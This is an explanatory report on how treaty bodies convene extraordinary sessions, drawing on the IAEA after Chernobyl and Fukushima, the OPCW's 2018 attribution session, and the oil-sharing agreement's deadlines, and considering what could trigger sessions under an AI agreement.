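# Extraordinary sessions and rapid convening in international regimes, and what could trigger them in an AI agreement

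## What an extraordinary session is and how one is called

An extraordinary session is a meeting of a treaty's parties (the states that have accepted its obligations, also called state parties), or of one of the treaty's organs, outside the regular calendar. A treaty may instead use the term "special session", "emergency session" or "extraordinary meeting". The parties to most modern treaties meet at set intervals to review how they are carrying out their obligations. An extraordinary session is for a matter that cannot wait for the next regular meeting, such as a reactor accident, a disease outbreak or an accusation that a party has broken the rules.

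Regularly scheduled conferences are a fairly recent practice. *Statute and Functions of the Conference of the Parties to a Treaty* (Fitzmaurice, 2023) traces the standing conference of the parties back to the environmental agreements that followed the United Nations' 1972 Stockholm conference, and says these conferences usually meet every one or two years. The Ramsar Convention on wetlands originally provided for conferences "as the necessity arises", and those conferences could only advise. The parties later amended the treaty to create a conference with the standing task of overseeing how members carried it out.

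They probably preferred scheduled meetings because meeting only when needed requires somebody to announce the need, and the announcement may sound like an accusation. A scheduled meeting takes place whether or not anyone is in trouble. Camenzuli's *The development of international environmental law* argues more broadly that such meetings let states coordinate policy, develop the law, supervise one another and put collective pressure on a state that falls behind, all with more flexibility than a formal dispute between two governments allows.

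Fixed dates also leave time for preparation. Under the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, quoted in the United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), the secretariat must send out any proposed amendment six months before the meeting that will vote on it. The parties to the treaty banning anti-personnel mines meet for about a week late in most years. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Meetings of the States Parties* lists the 2026 meeting for 30 November to 4 December.

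Relying on scheduled meetings causes delays. If an event is equally likely to fall on any day, the average wait for the next meeting is half the interval between meetings, which is six months on a yearly cycle and a year on a two-year cycle. If the event falls in the week after a conference closes, the wait is nearly the whole interval.

An AI agreement might need extraordinary sessions because developers now release markedly more capable models several times a year, so the systems on an annual conference's agenda may be out of date before the delegates arrive. An incident involving such a system can also spread across borders in hours.

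### The bodies that meet, and the staff who call them

A treaty may have several organs, and "calling a session" can mean calling any of them. The plenary body, in which every party has a seat, is usually called the conference of the parties, meeting of the parties or general assembly. Fitzmaurice describes it as the supreme organ of the environmental treaties. It has the most authority and is the slowest to convene.

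An executive body is a smaller organ of selected states that acts between plenary meetings. The best-known example is the United Nations Security Council, which has fifteen members. Many environmental treaties have only a bureau, a few officers whom the conference elects and who may act for it until it meets again. Names can mislead, since the Executive Body of the European convention on long-range air pollution is the plenary.

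Some expert committees have a seat for every party, some have limited membership, and some consist of individuals who take no instructions from a government. They usually establish facts or give scientific advice and leave political decisions to the states.

The secretariat is the treaty's permanent staff. It receives reports, circulates requests, drafts the agenda and sends invitations. For the protocol on illicit tobacco trade, for example, the secretariat prepares each provisional agenda together with the bureau, according to the WHO FCTC's *Meeting of the Parties*. This clerical role matters in an emergency because a request for a session has no effect until the secretariat has passed it on, and under some treaties the head of the secretariat can call the meeting without a request.

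### Four steps from event to decision

A rapid response has four steps: detecting an event, reporting it, convening a body, and having that body decide. A government, an inspector, a company or a laboratory may detect the event. Reporting often rests on a notification duty, which is an obligation to tell the other parties or the secretariat about a defined event within a set time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models contains an early, similar duty. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the code allows two days for reporting an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure.

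Suppose six states that share a river have a treaty, and a tank at a riverside factory begins to leak solvent that will reach a large downstream city's drinking-water intakes on day eight. The upstream government detects the leak on day one and reports it on day two. The secretariat gathers the six governments on day five, and on day six they agree to shut the intakes, two days before the solvent arrives. If the upstream government instead spent four extra days working out who was to blame before reporting the leak, and every later step took as long as before, the order to shut the intakes would come on day ten, two days too late. Losing four days to a broken sensor, a hunt for co-sponsors or a delegation without instructions would have the same result. Because these delays add up, being able to open a session overnight helps little if the news takes a week to reach the secretariat.

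The 1974 agreement by which oil-importing states founded the International Energy Agency sets a deadline for almost every step in responding to an oil shortage. Latvia's parliament annexed the current text to its law approving the agreement, *Par Nolīgumu par Starptautisko enerģētikas programmu* (Saeima, 2024). When the members' combined daily oil supply has fallen by at least 7 per cent of their normal consumption, or the agency's secretariat can reasonably expect such a fall, the secretariat must make a formal finding and report it immediately. A management committee then has 48 hours to meet and check the data, and another 48 to report to the Governing Board, on which every member country sits. The board must meet within 48 hours of receiving that report, and then has another 48 hours to stop, reduce or reschedule the emergency measures.

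Those measures are compulsory cuts in consumption and the sharing of whatever oil is available. If the board does nothing, they stand, and the members must carry them out within 15 days. Added together, the deadlines allow at most eight days from the finding to a binding result, and at most 23 from the finding to action in every country. The secretariat must report its finding at once, but reaching that finding is the only step for which the agreement sets no deadline.

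### Five ways to trigger a session

A trigger is the event, finding or request that starts the convening procedure. There are five kinds: a request from a set share of the parties, a request from a single party, a request from the executive body, an act of the head of the secretariat, and a defined event. Many treaties combine two or three.

A request from a share of the parties is the standard provision in environmental treaties. Under CITES (1973), the convention on trade in endangered species, the secretariat must call an extraordinary meeting when at least a third of the parties ask for one in writing. The United Nations climate convention, the UNFCCC, reaches the same fraction by another road: one party makes the request, the secretariat circulates it, and the others have six months to lend their support. A share requirement filters out private quarrels. It also obliges the state that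 is raising the alarm to canvass for allies while the event is still unfolding, and gives a state that would rather avoid the meeting time to canvass against it. (The climate conference can also schedule an extra session by its own decision, which helps with foreseeable business and hardly at all with a surprise, since the conference has to be sitting in order to decide.)

Where a single party can trigger a session, it needs no other party's support. In the oil agreement's version, any member may ask the secretariat for a finding. If none comes within 72 hours, that member can request a meeting of the management committee, which must take place within a further 48 hours. The right matters most to a state that is the only one to see a danger, or the only one willing to name it, but it is also the easiest of the five to misuse.

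The only treaty that governments have written specifically about AI is the 2024 framework convention of the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the European Union. Article 23 contains three of the five triggers: the head of the secretariat, a majority of the parties and an executive body. It instructs the organisation's Secretary General to convene the conference of the parties "whenever necessary", and the Secretary General must do so if a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers asks. The Committee is the Council of Europe's governing organ. It functions as an executive body but differs from one in form, because it sits above the treaty and represents all the organisation's members. The convention sets no fixed interval between meetings and only commits the parties to "consult periodically".

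Nobody can use these triggers yet because the convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to Wahl in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe 2026), but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed no other ratification among the 21 signatories in October. The convention also excludes national defence and most research on systems that are not yet available for use, although the parties' duty to exchange information does extend to risks that have come up in research. A conference called over an unreleased model might therefore first have to decide whether the convention covers the model.

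Not all heads of secretariats have the Secretary General's freedom to open a session. Under the *Rules of Procedure* of the Nairobi Convention, a treaty on the East African marine environment, the Executive Director may request an extraordinary meeting, but it goes ahead only if enough parties support it. This power to propose a session is much weaker than the power to open one, but it lets an official who has seen the reports put the question to governments when none of them wants to be first.

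The last kind of trigger is a defined event, such as crossing the 7 per cent threshold in the oil agreement. The trigger is automatic if the treaty obliges a body to meet, without a further vote, once somebody has established that the event has happened. No state has to accuse another or collect signatures. The difficulty comes earlier, in the drafting, because the drafters must describe the event years in advance and choose who will certify that it has happened.

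Whoever starts the procedure may also shape what the session can discuss. Under the South Pacific environment convention (text held by SPREP, the regional environment programme), an extraordinary meeting considers the items in the request and can add others only if every party attending agrees. A carelessly worded request could therefore leave delegates unable to discuss the issue they came to address.

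### Decisions, recommendations and amendments

Once a body has met, it can produce a decision, a recommendation or an amendment. A decision settles a matter under powers the treaty already gives the body. A recommendation is a request that the parties are free to decline. An amendment changes the treaty's text. In the river example, the six governments might decide to shut the intakes, if their treaty let them order that. They might recommend that every member inspect its own storage tanks. To ban the solvent from the whole river basin, they would probably have to amend the treaty.

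A body can adopt a decision or a recommendation before the delegates go home, but an amendment takes longer because it normally has to go back to national governments for ratification. According to the United Nations handbook, an amendment usually binds only the states that formally accept it. Two sets of rules then apply under the same treaty for a while, and sometimes permanently.

A document called a "decision" may not be legally binding. The conference of the World Health Organization's tobacco convention may take the decisions "necessary to promote its effective implementation", but the trade lawyer Lukasz Gruszczynski argues, as Fitzmaurice reports, that this wording is not enough to create new obligations for states that never agreed to them. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, by contrast, expressly lets its parties impose binding obligations. Legal scholars have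 not found a rule that covers both treaties. The Institute of International Law's *Status and Functions of the Conferences or Meetings of Parties* (2025), a resolution on environmental treaties, concludes that the legal effects of such decisions can be determined only case by case.

### False alarms and suppressed alarms

A trigger can fail in two ways. In a false alarm, states hold a session or declare an emergency over an event that did not warrant it. In a suppressed alarm, an event warranted a session, but somebody hid it, reported it late or blocked the meeting.

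Rules that prevent needless extraordinary sessions tend to make necessary ones easier to block, and vice versa. If a single state can demand a meeting, few real emergencies will go unheard, but some meetings will be held only for show. If half the members must agree first, most of those meetings won't happen, but a state with enough allies can keep its accident off the agenda. The number of signatures required matters only at the convening step. If a government suppresses an alarm at the detection or reporting step, it will never lead to a request for a session, however easy sessions are to call.

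A false alarm also leaves a record of a session, with a date, a list of delegates and usually some angry speeches, while a suppressed alarm may leave nothing unless an outsider finds it. A count of past sessions will therefore tend to make false alarms look like the more common problem, whether or not they are.

The oil agreement deals with both by changing the burden of proof according to who raised the alarm. When the secretariat makes a finding, after a required consultation with the oil companies, the emergency measures go ahead unless a special majority of the Governing Board votes to stop them. A few reluctant governments therefore cannot block the measures by withholding their votes. When the secretariat has made no finding and a single country requests action, the board must meet, but the measures go ahead only if a majority agrees that the conditions are met. A single state can thus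 get a hearing within days, but it has to persuade others before oil is rationed. All of this depends on a quantity that officials can measure. Barrels per day are fairly easy to count, whereas after a suspected gas attack or hidden outbreak, states may still be arguing about whether anything happened when the session opens.

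## Nuclear accidents: the IAEA after Chernobyl and Fukushima

Radiation is easy to measure, and a radiation alarm in Sweden gave Western Europe its first sign of the April 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine. Five months later, governments adopted two treaties on nuclear accidents at a special session of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna organisation that promotes civil nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. People who expect a serious AI incident to push governments into an agreement often cite this quick response, but governments working through the IAEA produced no new treaty after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan.

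### A slow conference and a fast board

The IAEA's plenary body, the General Conference, normally meets every September. Its executive body, the Board of Governors, has 35 member governments. Under Article V of the IAEA Statute, the Director General, who heads the secretariat, convenes special sessions of the Conference "at the request of the Board of Governors or of a majority of members".

Under the 1989 version of the IAEA's *Rules of Procedure of the General Conference*, a single member can request a special session, but the Director General must then poll the others, and a majority must concur within 30 days. The session must open within 90 days of that concurrence, or of a request from the Board, and members must get at least 30 days' notice. A member's request could therefore take up to four months to produce a session, and even a Board request takes at least a month unless the Conference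 sets its own rules aside. The provisional agenda contains only the items in the request and any that the Board proposes. Adding an urgent item later requires a two-thirds vote.

The Board can move much faster. The Statute lets it decide when to meet, and Rule 11 of the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* says it must meet at the request of any one of its 35 members, its chairman or the Director General. Governors get 72 hours' notice, which the chairman may waive in exceptional circumstances. A state without a seat on the Board can request a meeting only on an urgent matter connected with nuclear inspections. Rule 8 requires the Director General to report to the Board "as a matter of urgency any fact which may require its intervention". Once the Board meets, a majority of its members can call the Conference.

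### From the explosion to the treaties

The Chernobyl reactor exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not tell its neighbours. The Swedish radiation protection authority (SSI) learned of raised radiation levels at the Forsmark nuclear plant at about 10 a.m. on 28 April, according to its own account, *Chernobyl its impact on Sweden* (1986). Monitors at the gate had sounded as workers were leaving. The workers had just crossed open ground, and levels inside the reactor buildings were normal, so the contamination had probably come from somewhere else.

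Sweden's embassy in Moscow told the Soviet authorities that a severe accident had probably happened in the south-west of their country. Kyiv Post reports that they denied it, and that they still confirmed nothing when the embassy asked again in the afternoon. That evening the state news agency TASS released a few sentences admitting that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl. UPI (1986) reported that it was the first nuclear accident the Soviet Union had ever acknowledged. The Soviet authorities had suppressed the alarm for nearly three days, and this ended because the wind had carried radioactive material to Sweden, which had good instruments to detect it.

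| Date | Days since the accident | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 28 April 1986 | 2 | Forsmark's monitors sound; Moscow announces the accident |
| 21 May | 25 | The Board decides to convene experts to draft two agreements |
| 13 June | 48 | The Board requests a special session of the General Conference |
| 21 July to 15 August | 86 to 111 | Experts from 62 states agree both texts in Vienna |
| 25 to 29 August | 121 to 125 | Soviet specialists explain the accident to some 500 foreign and IAEA experts |
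| 24 to 26 September | 151 to 153 | The special session adopts both conventions |
| 27 October | 184 | The notification convention enters into force |
| 26 February 1987 | 306 | The assistance convention enters into force |

Individual governments prompted much of the early response. A week after the accident, the Soviet Union invited Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, who went to Moscow and Kiev with two nuclear experts and saw the damaged plant from the air. Austria's chancellor proposed conventions on notification and assistance in mid-May, and West Germany urged special sessions of both the Board and the Conference. The Board held one, as the title of the IAEA's *Statement Summarizing Decisions Taken at the Special Session* (1986) indicates.

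The special session of the Conference was the least hurried part of the process. It opened 103 days after the Board's request, 13 days past the limit, so the delegates began by suspending the rule that set the limit. The IAEA's *Record of the First Plenary Meeting* (1987) gives the reason for the delay, which was that the Board wanted the session to fall immediately before the regular annual one on 29 September. Calling a special session therefore gained five days. It probably also helped by giving the drafters a deadline, bringing ministers to Vienna, and having only one substantive item on the IAEA's *Provisional Agenda* (1986). But the 25 days the Board took to start the drafting mattered most.

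### What the two conventions require

The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), the Board's report to the session, contains both texts as the experts agreed them. The notification convention applies when an accident at a party's nuclear facilities releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border in a way "that could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The party must then "forthwith notify" the IAEA and the states that may be physically affected, and promptly send them what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather and its own protective measures. It must also maintain a contact point that others can reach at any hour.

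The drafters set no deadline in hours and no radiation level, so in practice the government that has had the accident judges whether the duty to notify applies. Austria's expert wanted states to agree on a worldwide definition of "radiological safety significance" as soon as possible after adoption. Drafters of a duty to report AI incidents will have the same difficulty with the word "serious". The convention also doesn't require any organ to meet after a notification, even of a meltdown, although any member of the Board may then demand a meeting under the Board's own rules.

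Under the assistance convention, a party that needs help may ask any other party or the IAEA. A party that receives a request must promptly decide whether it can help and on what terms, and may refuse. The requesting state directs the work on its own territory and may have to pay for the help. The American expert said that the United States would expect reimbursement, though it might waive the bill.

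Each convention would take effect thirty days after only three states had consented to it. Two days before the session opened, the secretariat informed delegations in the IAEA's *Action by States Following the Adoption of Conventions at the Special Session* (1986) that representatives with the necessary powers could sign in the conference building immediately after adoption. Enough of them signed without requiring later ratification for the notification convention to reach three consents that same day. The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) took effect on 27 October, and the assistance convention followed four months later.

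A treaty in force among three countries covers few reactors. Several governments filled part of the gap by declaring that they would apply the conventions provisionally, according to the IAEA's *Arrangements for Provisional Implementation of the Conventions Adopted at the Special Session* (1986). The UN General Assembly's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Sixty-Fifth Meeting* (1986) records Blix's statement that some 60 states had signed by 11 November. He added that the Soviet Union, which had been slow to report Chernobyl in April, had immediately reported a recent accident on one of its nuclear submarines in the Atlantic.

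### Why the drafting took four weeks

Blix told the special session that there was "no inherent need for the work of international organizations to be slow". These two treaties were completed quickly, but they had some unusual advantages.

When the experts met in July, much of the technical wording already existed. In 1982 the IAEA had set up two groups to write guidelines on mutual assistance and on exchanging information, and an IAEA volume of the negotiating papers contains both sets of guidelines and working drafts of the two agreements. The guidelines were voluntary. Turning them into draft conventions took considerable political will, according to Austria's expert, and Chernobyl created it.

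The IAEA also had a headquarters, interpreters and lawyers, and the Soviet Union was already a member. Nobody had to negotiate, in the middle of the Cold War, over who would host the talks. A week after the session, Blix told members that the secretariat could adapt an existing internal structure to handle notifications.

The obligations were narrow, and the experts narrowed them further to get agreement. Many delegations wanted a duty to report every nuclear accident with effects abroad, including accidents with nuclear weapons. Until the day before the final meeting, the American expert had instructions to oppose even an implicit reference to weapons. The compromise was an extra article under which states "may notify" accidents outside the main duty, and the nuclear-weapon states indicated that they would do so voluntarily. Austria's expert complained that the compromise was "at a comparatively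 low level", and Ireland's regretted that states would not have to report all accidents.

Neither convention covered compensation for damage abroad or the binding safety standards with international inspection that Austria's foreign minister called for at the special session. The IAEA's *Draft resolution recommended by the Committee of the Whole* referred these and the session's other unfinished proposals to the Board.

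Soviet consent may have been the least predictable element. But once the world knew about Chernobyl, Moscow had little to lose by accepting a duty to report future accidents, and doing so could help it recover some credibility. By then the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was calling for an "international safety regime", and Blix described the report that Soviet specialists gave in August as very frank.

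### Fukushima and the amendment that failed

Blix had warned in 1986 that binding safety standards would be harder to agree on, partly because reactors differ so much in type and location. Governments did not adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety until 1994. It commits its parties to general principles and requires them to review one another's national reports every three years. The convention was in force when an earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi plant on 11 March 2011. Japan informed the IAEA the same day. Most of the radioactive material released into the air fell in the Pacific.

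Ministers met in Vienna from 20 to 24 June 2011 and issued a declaration. In September the IAEA's members endorsed a voluntary Action Plan on Nuclear Safety.

Article 23 of the safety convention also lets the parties call an extraordinary meeting in two ways. They can vote for one by simple majority while they are already meeting, with abstentions counting as votes. Alternatively, one party can request it in writing, and if a majority supports the request, the meeting must be held within six months. The parties happened to have a regular review meeting in April 2011 and agreed there to hold an extraordinary one, so the six-month limit did not apply. They chose August 2012, 17 months after the accident. This gave countries time to check their own plants and report their findings, but it meant that the meeting, although legally extraordinary, was not a rapid response.

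The 2012 meeting revised the guidance for national reports and set up a working group on making the convention more effective. Switzerland wanted stronger measures and proposed an amendment requiring operators to build new plants in ways that prevent accidents and limit long-term contamination beyond the site. Governments would apply the same objective when looking for improvements to existing plants. In 2014 the parties voted to send the proposal to a diplomatic conference. The conference met on 9 February 2015 but could not agree on the amendment, which the United States and others opposed. It instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety by consensus. The declaration includes much of the substance of the Swiss proposal as non-binding principles.

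The Swiss amendment could have led to expensive work on ageing reactors, whereas the 1986 notification duty required little more than a staffed telephone and a willingness to report accidents. The amendment also needed ratification by three-quarters of the parties before it could take effect for any of them.

### The Board in wartime

Since 2022 governments have repeatedly used the Board's short-notice rule in response to war. Canada and Poland requested a session after Russia invaded Ukraine, and it opened on 2 March 2022. The next day the Board adopted a resolution, by 26 votes to 2 with 5 abstentions, calling on Russia to stop all actions against Ukraine's nuclear facilities. Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia plant, the largest in Europe, on 4 March. When drones struck the plant in April 2024, Ukraine and Russia blamed each other and both requested a special session, but the Board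 adopted nothing.

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the Board met on 16 June. It met again on 23 June, the day after American strikes, because Director General Rafael Grossi had called a meeting overnight. Neither meeting produced a resolution. The Board had formally found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations on 12 June, at a regular session. In all these cases the rules worked as designed and governments met within days. They got a briefing from the only organisation with inspectors in both countries, which is of some use when the belligerents' accounts conflict, but the Board has no power to stop military action.

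### Do disasters produce agreements?

Writers on AI governance use the term "warning shot" for an event that makes a larger future danger plain to governments and the public. Some hope that one would lead to a treaty, as Chernobyl did, but other cases make this look less reliable. In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped. American regulators rewrote their rules, and the IAEA introduced voluntary measures, including expert reviews of plants at their governments' invitation, but no treaty followed.

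The ozone layer is the other standard example of success. Chemists warned in 1974 that common refrigerants and propellants could destroy it, scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987. But by the time scientists reported the hole, governments had negotiated a framework convention and manufacturers were working on substitutes.

In both successes, the harm crossed borders, its cause was reasonably clear, and an organisation already working on the subject had a draft or a remedy ready. With so few cases, all of them famous, nobody can say how much each condition contributed. Fukushima is the most informative comparison because it resembled Chernobyl in so many ways. The same organisation responded, both accidents received the top rating on the international severity scale, and nobody disputed the source of the radiation. Fukushima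 differed in that it did much less harm abroad and the main proposal it prompted was costly.

After Chernobyl, governments agreed on notification and assistance in five months but took eight years to agree on general safety principles, even though the fallout had reached much of Europe. The difference suggests that how much an agreement demanded of governments mattered a good deal. A disaster seems to speed up measures that officials have already partly drafted and that demand little of governments. If so, an AI incident is more likely to produce a duty to report the next one than limits on what developers may build, and even that duty will probably depend on somebody having drafted it beforehand.

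## Chemical attacks in Syria and Salisbury: special sessions of the OPCW

After a chemical attack, governments may agree that people died of poison gas but disagree about who released it, whereas nobody disputed the source of the Chernobyl radiation once Moscow had admitted the accident. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons, and its parties check on one another through the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. In June 2018 they held a special session over attacks in Syria, Britain and elsewhere, and voted to let OPCW staff name the perpetrators. The session opened within the treaty's 30-day limit, but Russia and several other states called the decision unlawful.

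### Who may call a special session

The OPCW's plenary body, the Conference of the States Parties, normally meets once a year. Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, it holds a special session if it decides to, if the 41-member Executive Council requests one, or if any party requests one with the support of a third of the parties. (The treaty's periodic review conferences also count as special sessions.) The session must open within 30 days after the Director-General receives the request, unless the request specifies otherwise. During the treaty's negotiation, the limit was 30 to 45 days, according to a paper from IAI, an Italian research institute.

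The OPCW's *Rules of Procedure of the Conference of the States Parties* (2013) leave little of that month for gathering support. The Director-General must immediately circulate a party's request and ask the others whether they concur, but must also give at least 21 days' notice of the session. If the 30 days run from the original request, as the wording suggests, the requesting state has about nine days to find supporters. The Council has the same nine days to draw up an agenda, which may contain only the items in the request. Adding an urgent item later requires a two-thirds vote. The process is still much faster than at the IAEA's General Conference, where a member needs majority support and may wait four months.

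The Executive Council can meet sooner. The OPCW's *Rules of Procedure of the Executive Council* (1997) let the Council's chairman, any Council member or the Director-General call a meeting, normally on 72 hours' notice. A party without a seat can also call one if it wants help clarifying whether another party is complying.

The shortest deadline applies to a challenge inspection, in which one party demands that inspectors visit a site in another. The Council must meet within 12 hours. The inspection goes ahead by default, as emergency measures do under the oil-sharing agreement, unless three-quarters of all Council members vote to stop it. No party asked for a challenge inspection in the treaty's first two decades, so nobody knows how the 12-hour rule would work under pressure.

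The Council can meet faster than the Conference, but it needs more agreement to act. A decision on substance takes two-thirds of all 41 members, or 28 votes, so abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting no. The Conference needs only two-thirds of those who vote for or against. States that have many supporters but also many undecided colleagues therefore have good reason to prefer the Conference.

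### The Council's decision of September 2013

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States threatened air strikes, then negotiated with Russia, and on 14 September the two governments agreed on a framework for eliminating Syria's chemical weapons. Syria submitted its accession the same day.

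The treaty would not take effect for Syria until 14 October. To avoid losing a month, Syria agreed to apply it provisionally, and the Council invited the Syrian government to its meeting as a non-party (OPCW, 2013). The Council adopted its decision at 12:38 a.m., shortly before the UN Security Council was due to vote in New York. A spokesman said it was effective immediately (Hürriyet Daily News, *Chemical watchdog adopts Syrian disarmament plan*). The decision is dated 27 September, 37 days after the attack.

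The OPCW's *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) consists largely of deadlines. Syria had seven days to supply details of its stockpile and 30 days to submit a full declaration. Inspectors had to start work by 1 October and had the right to enter any site in the country. Syria had to destroy its production equipment by 1 November and eliminate everything else in the first half of 2014.

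The Council also set a nearly automatic trigger for its own meetings. If the Director-General reported that Syria was late or uncooperative, the Council would meet within 24 hours to consider taking the matter to the Security Council.

The Security Council endorsed the plan (OPCW, *Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council at its Thirty-Third Meeting*, 2013). Its Resolution 2118 bound Syria under the UN Charter as well as the Convention. The Council also threatened coercive measures if Syria broke the resolution's terms, but imposing them would require another vote, which Russia could veto.

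In September 2013 the Council had little left to negotiate, because the United States and Russia had already agreed on the substance and Syria had consented under the threat of air strikes. The Council seems to have regarded these circumstances as exceptional, since it wrote that the decision "does not create any precedent for the future". The secretariat was still sending monthly reports under the decision in the spring of 2026, when it issued the 151st (OPCW, 2026).

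### From the lost investigation to the request

As chemical attacks in Syria continued, an OPCW fact-finding mission investigated them, but it could report only whether chemical weapons were used, not who used them. In 2015 the Security Council therefore created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify the perpetrators. The mechanism found Syrian forces responsible for three attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. It attributed two other attacks to the armed group Islamic State. Russia rejected the findings against Syria and in November 2017 blocked renewal of the mechanism's mandate. According to *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018), Russia then vetoed several attempts to replace the mechanism.

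Two attacks in the spring of 2018 made the gap harder to ignore. On 4 March somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer, with a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Britain asked the OPCW to check its analysis of the poison. Hart (2018) explains in *Confrontation at the OPCW* that the experts assessed the agent but did not attribute responsibility, because that lay outside their mandate. In early April an attack killed dozens of people in Douma, near Damascus.

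The OPCW was also under pressure. On 13 April, Dutch intelligence officers stopped a Russian military intelligence team preparing to hack the OPCW's networks from near its headquarters. The Dutch government made this public only in October.

On 18 May a French-led coalition of 34 countries called for a special session, and on 29 May Britain requested one together with Australia, Bulgaria, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Poland, Romania and the United States. When the Executive Council met on 4 June to discuss the request, China, Iran, Russia, Syria and Venezuela submitted a statement questioning the requesters' motives. They could not block the session, because the request needed only the support of 64 states. The next day the OPCW announced that more than 64 had supported it (OPCW 2018).

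The session opened on 26 June, 28 days after the letter and exactly 21 days after the announcement, so it could hardly have opened sooner under the notice rule. But it came more than eleven weeks after Douma and about seven months after Russia blocked the joint mechanism's renewal, so most of the delay came before anyone requested a session. The requesting governments had tried the Security Council first, and some preparation for the session was probably under way before they sent the letter.

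### Two days in The Hague

Delegates from 152 states attended, more than at any previous meeting of the Conference, according to *Chemical Weapons Convention* (Johnson, 2018), a statement to the British parliament by the foreign secretary. The only substantive agenda item was "Upholding the global ban against chemical weapons use". Opponents contested it, and the Conference approved the agenda by 98 votes to 9.

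Britain had submitted a draft decision four days earlier, with 30 co-sponsors. Russia and China had submitted a rival text, which they later withdrew in favour of one from Burundi. Under the treaty the Conference must seek consensus on matters of substance before it votes. If there is no consensus, the chair defers the vote for 24 hours and keeps trying to reach one, which is why a session on one subject needed a second day.

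The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) records five proposed amendments to the British draft, from Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi. Delegates debated each one briefly and voted on it separately. None won more than 23 votes, and between 76 and 79 states opposed each one. The delegates then adopted the British draft by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions according to McLeish's *Chemical weapons*, a survey of 2018 for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Burundi withdrew its text.

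The opposition went beyond Russia's usual allies. India voted against all five amendments and the decision, and South Africa and the Philippines also voted against the decision. Hart had thought a proposal without consensus would probably not get enough support, which was reasonable given how rarely OPCW members had voted on such matters.

The opponents did not use Rule 64, which lets any delegation demand a vote on whether the Conference is competent to adopt a proposal before it votes on the proposal itself. The official report mentions no such motion. The opponents would almost certainly have lost that vote, and a recorded vote in favour of the Conference's competence would have weakened the legal case they made afterwards.

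### What the decision lets the secretariat do

The OPCW decision *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) condemns attacks in Iraq, Malaysia, Syria and Britain. The Malaysian case was the killing of a North Korean citizen with the nerve agent VX in Kuala Lumpur in 2017.

Paragraph 10 gives the secretariat a new mandate to identify the perpetrators in Syria "by identifying and reporting on all information potentially relevant to the origin" of the weapons. The mandate covers cases where the fact-finding mission has found use or likely use of chemical weapons, and cases on which the joint mechanism never issued a report. The secretariat must report regularly to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General, preserve its information, and share it with a UN body that the General Assembly created in 2016 to help prosecute crimes in Syria.

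The mandate is narrower outside Syria. Under paragraph 20, a party investigating a possible chemical attack on its own territory can ask the Director-General for experts to help identify those responsible. Britain could therefore have asked for help over Salisbury, but other countries could not have demanded an investigation there. Outside Syria, they cannot demand one even if a government has attacked its own people.

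The decision permits the secretariat to draw a conclusion and publish it, but contains no penalties and creates no new power to enter a site or compel a witness.

### The dispute over the Conference's powers

Two days after the vote, the Russian Foreign Ministry argued in *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018) that the treaty gives none of the OPCW's organs a mandate to attribute responsibility for violations. The ministry said that states had joined an organisation that verifies declarations and inspects sites, and that they would have to amend the treaty under Article XV if they wanted it to do more. Iran took the same position. At the review conference that November, Malaysia's ambassador called the decision a "rushed job".

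Russia also argued that only the Security Council may take coercive measures against states, and that attribution is a major part of that power. It objected to the Conference's reliance on the joint mechanism's findings because the OPCW had neither set up nor supervised the mechanism.

Both routes Russia offered would have given opponents a veto. Russia has one in the Security Council, and Syria alone could have blocked an amendment, because Article XV provides that an amendment of this kind fails if any party votes against it at the amendment conference. This explains why the supporters avoided both routes, though it is irrelevant to whether Russia read the treaty correctly.

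The supporters relied on Article VIII, which in paragraph 19 lets the Conference take decisions on "any questions, matters or issues related to this Convention" that a party raises. Paragraph 20 requires the Conference to review compliance and act to promote the treaty's purpose, and paragraph 37 requires the secretariat to carry out functions that the Conference delegates to it. The decision also cites a passage in the treaty's verification annex that requires inspectors investigating an alleged attack to include in their report any information they collect, through laboratory analysis or otherwise, that might help to identify the origin of the weapons.

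The supporters' strongest argument rests on the Conference's duty to review compliance. A party that uses chemical weapons breaks the treaty, so the Conference can hardly review whether Syria has complied without considering whether Syria carried out the attacks. Article VIII also requires the Executive Council to bring grave and urgent cases to the UN, with its "relevant information and conclusions". That requirement is hard to reconcile with the view that nobody in the OPCW may reach a conclusion about who was responsible.

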